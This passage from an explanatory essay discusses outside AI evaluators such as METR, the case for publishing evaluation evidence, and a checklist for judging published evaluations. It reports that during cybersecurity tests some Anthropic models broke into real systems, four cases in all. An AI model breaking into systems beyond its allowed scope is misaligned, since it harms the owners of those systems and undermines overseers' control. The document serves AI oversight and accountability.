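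*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more modest role for evaluators, one that suits METR better. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Outside investigators can still produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards.

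Publishing the evidence would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because other experts could see how they reached their conclusions. This partly answers Gyges, since readers who could check METR's reasoning would not have to rely on its independence. Cotra says that METR came fairly close to this standard in its Hugging Face investigation, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of it, so Gyges's objection is stronger in that case.

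Voluntary access has already led a company to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and identified three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff, while collecting material to share with METR, then found another set of records that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR had no power to demand any of this, but Anthropic looked at its records again because an outsider was going to read them.

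METR can be a useful investigator even though it has little power to restrain companies. No law would have given it comparable access in 2026, and refusing to work on voluntary terms would have left the public knowing less. The danger is that companies and politicians will treat METR as a substitute for a regulator. One of Gyges's suggestions is that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap, and METR could do it whatever governments decide.

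### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

A reader can learn a lot about an outside evaluation from its section on methods, or from the lack of one. These questions apply to any evaluator:

- **Did the evaluators test the version that people will use?** ARC's tests of early versions of GPT-4 did not settle what the released model could do.
- **What could they do with the model?** If they could only send prompts, a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. If they fine-tuned it and it still failed, the evidence is much better.
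- **Did they gather evidence themselves?** A review of a company's own report can find bad arguments, but it will usually miss incidents that the company left out or never noticed.
- **How much time and how many people did they have?** A team with five days may have had to choose between checking its results and running more tests.
- **Could the company stop publication, remove evidence or withdraw quietly?** A statement that there were no redactions is more informative if the evaluators also say what they were allowed to see.
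- **Would the evaluators lose anything by publishing bad news?** Fees are the obvious case, but future access and friendships can matter too.
- **How far does the published evidence support the conclusion?** Where it runs out, the reader is trusting the evaluator's judgement, and should look for cases in which that judgement proved right or wrong.
- **What did the company do next?** If the evaluators found a serious fault, there should be a later report saying whether the company fixed it, preferably from someone who checked.
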